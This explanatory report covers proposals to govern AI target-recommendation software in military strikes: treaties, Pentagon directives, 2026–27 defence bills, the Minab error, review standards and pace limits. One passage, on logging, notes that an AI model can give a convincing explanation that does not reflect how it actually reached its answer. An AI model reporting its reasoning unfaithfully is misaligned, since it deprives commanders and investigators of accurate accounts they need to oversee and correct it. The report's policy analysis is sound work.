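Blanchard and Bruun write that governments could add AI decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no specific approach. They find that the similarities and differences between decision support and autonomous weapons could justify any of these options, and they recommend that governments consider whether separate talks are needed. Adding the subject to the existing talks would avoid the need for a new forum, but those talks have lasted more than a decade without producing a treaty.

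The table shows which texts cover software that only recommends targets.

| Text | Does it cover target recommendations? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Yes, through the duties of the people who use them | On states that have joined; customary rules bind the others |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | No | On the Pentagon, which can rewrite it |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Yes, as part of military AI in general | No |
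| UN draft text on autonomous weapons | Not if the software only recommends | No |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2026 | Partly, through a duty to assess AI models | Yes, on the Pentagon |
| Senate defence bill for fiscal year 2027 | Partly, through rules on military AI | Only if it becomes law |

States that endorse the Political Declaration, an American initiative, agree that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This includes the analysts and commanders whom Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But the declaration sets no training standard and no penalty, so an armed force could claim to comply after very little training, such as one slide about automation bias. Because it is unclear whether training explains the West Point cadets' results, measuring whether staff catch errors would be better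 than counting their hours in class.

The main UN talks take place in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Drafts discussed there have included measures to reduce automation bias among operators. The group was due to report to a conference of the convention's members in November 2026. Because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, even a binding agreement might not apply to an analyst who trusts a target list too much.

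### When checking is worth the delay

Military officials object to extra checks because delay can also kill people. A missile crew may fire while an analyst is still studying a map, and an enemy who survives the first day can attack on the second. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons, under which commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. This is reasonable for equipment that protects troops from drones, but a similar rule for target lists could make it easier to approve a doubtful target than to refuse it.

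How much delay matters depends on the target. Suppose that 5% of the entries on a list are wrong, an extra check would catch 80% of them, and each strike on a wrong target would kill ten civilians. The check would then save an average of 0.4 lives per target. Delaying the strike would lose as many lives on average if it created a 1 in 25 chance of an enemy attack that killed ten people. That chance could be much higher if the target is a missile crew preparing to launch, and would probably be much lower if it is an office on a naval base.

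The calculation treats each target separately, but commanders may want to hit many at once so that the enemy cannot move equipment or organise a response. That military advantage is greater for some targets than for others. Planners could attack radars and missile batteries on the first day and leave an unverified office until someone has checked it.

### What each proposal would fix

Testing before use could reveal that software fails in snow or marks medics as targets. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require the Pentagon to demonstrate that AI systems for using force make errors no more often than trained human operators. This requirement doesn't account for the number of targets. Software that let a force process ten times as many targets would need one-tenth the error rate to keep the daily number of mistakes the same.

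Senator Adam Schiff's bill proposes a better test, with realistic numbers of civilians present and an assessment of how people and machines work together. The testing would delay deployment, and troops might have to do without a useful tool in the meantime, but it would not delay urgent strikes once the system is in use. To find errors like the one at Minab, however, testers would have to include old and contradictory records as well as pictures.

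Records would help investigators establish why a mistake happened. The Aegis tapes from the Vincennes showed that the aircraft was climbing when crew members remembered it diving. A log could help settle the conflicting accounts of the warnings before Minab. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want logs of an AI model's reasoning. They suggest that suppliers might have to show that this reasoning is faithful, because a model can give a convincing explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. Software can keep most of these records automatically, so the objection about delay is weak here. The main drawbacks are the need to protect secret data and the added caution of officers who may have to defend their decisions later.

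Minimum review standards would address the very short checks that Israeli officers described. A minimum time would be easy to enforce, but a reviewer could just wait for it to pass. Requiring an independent review and a search for civilian use would be better. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. That would not be enough if every stage relied on the same database entry, as happened at Minab. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or unusual results for further human review, but this would also miss a wrong entry that everyone trusted.

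Independent checks require more staff, and some would take too long when troops are under fire. A standard could allow shorter checks when a threat is immediate, provided the officer records the reason. Some officers would call too many threats immediate, but the records would at least show how often they used the exception.

Limits on pace go further, because they would stop a force from approving more planned targets than its staff could check. If 20 reviewers each worked ten hours a day and needed an hour per target, the limit would be 200 targets a day. To approve 1,000, commanders would need 100 reviewers or a faster method that was equally reliable. A limit on pace would address the risk that AI lengthens the target list while the number of reviewers stays the same, but it is also the proposal most open to the military objection, since a fixed daily limit could leave dangerous targets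 intact. A limit that applied only to fixed sites posing no immediate threat would be easier to justify.

None of the six Senate bills that Just Security compares specifies how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western armed forces cannot both keep their current form of oversight and use AI targeting at machine speed. It recommends that allied governments agree now on which judgements humans must make, and use AI to improve oversight as well. Using AI for oversight is more practical than asking people to read faster, provided that the program that checks a target doesn't rely on the same data as the one that proposed it.

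Before a war begins, funded civilian-harm teams could look for schools, clinics and signs that a building's use has changed. The Pentagon had cut most of this work before Minab. Just Security argues that decision-support systems should fit into these teams' procedures, and that evaluators should test whether the software can recognise civilian activity as well as military equipment. The teams' salaries and training cost money in peacetime, but work done before a war does not delay the first strike. The objection that such checks cause delay applies mainly to new targets that appear during the fighting.

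Publishing investigations would help outsiders see whether a force had corrected the cause of a mistake. It could also reveal intelligence sources or show an enemy how to hide targets, but the Pentagon could remove those details and still state what the reviewers saw, which checks they skipped and what it had changed. Families of the dead have an interest in knowing this, whether or not it improves future targeting.

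### Congress and the Minab report

Most proposals before Congress depend on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act for fiscal year 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before that framework is ready.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill for fiscal year 2027 with broader rules on military AI. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would require commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force and ban the use of AI to apply such force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The committee still largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize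 uses" of the technology, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The proposed rules could partly close the gap in Directive 3000.09. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon would need some kind of governance for the decision-support systems it used to plan strikes in Iran. But "appropriate" human judgement could mean spending an hour checking separate evidence or a few seconds looking at a score. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called the same undefined word in Slotkin's bill a loophole that could make the bill meaningless. Kelly's bill is more specific because it would require commanders or operators to understand the context in which they use a weapon.

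Gillibrand's bill would instead require senior officials to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, including lethal targeting, and to notify Congress, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. This could stop the Pentagon from adopting an untested system without a senior official taking responsibility, but it would not ensure that someone checked each target once the system was in use.

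The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. The bill includes a programme for reporting and correcting AI failures, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, says the Senate draft also provides for collecting such incidents. The value of either measure would depend on what counts as an AI failure. If officials classified Minab as a database error, they might leave it out, even if staff had wrongly expected Maven to detect the error.

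The Senate bill stalled in July, when Democrats blocked debate on it because they objected to its cost and to Trump's military actions involving Iran. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The commission is a House body that cannot pass legislation. A week later, Briseño (2026), in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, reported a letter in which Democratic lawmakers said the Pentagon had prioritized adopting AI over governing it effectively.

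The House bill would also require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. The Straits Times says the Senate draft has similar language that also covers other civilian-harm investigations. The Pentagon says its Minab inquiry is still going on, so the House bill's 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon chose to call the work complete. A fixed date would be harder to avoid. Giving the report to a committee would not guarantee that the public, or the families in Minab, could read it.

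On 17 November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final defence bill. Democrats had won control of both chambers for the next Congress and promised close oversight of the Pentagon, while Republicans wanted to secure their priorities before handing over control. Senator Tim Kaine expected lawmakers to settle the bill and a dispute over defence spending together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If lawmakers do not finish the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse, along with its rules on AI and its deadline for the Minab report.
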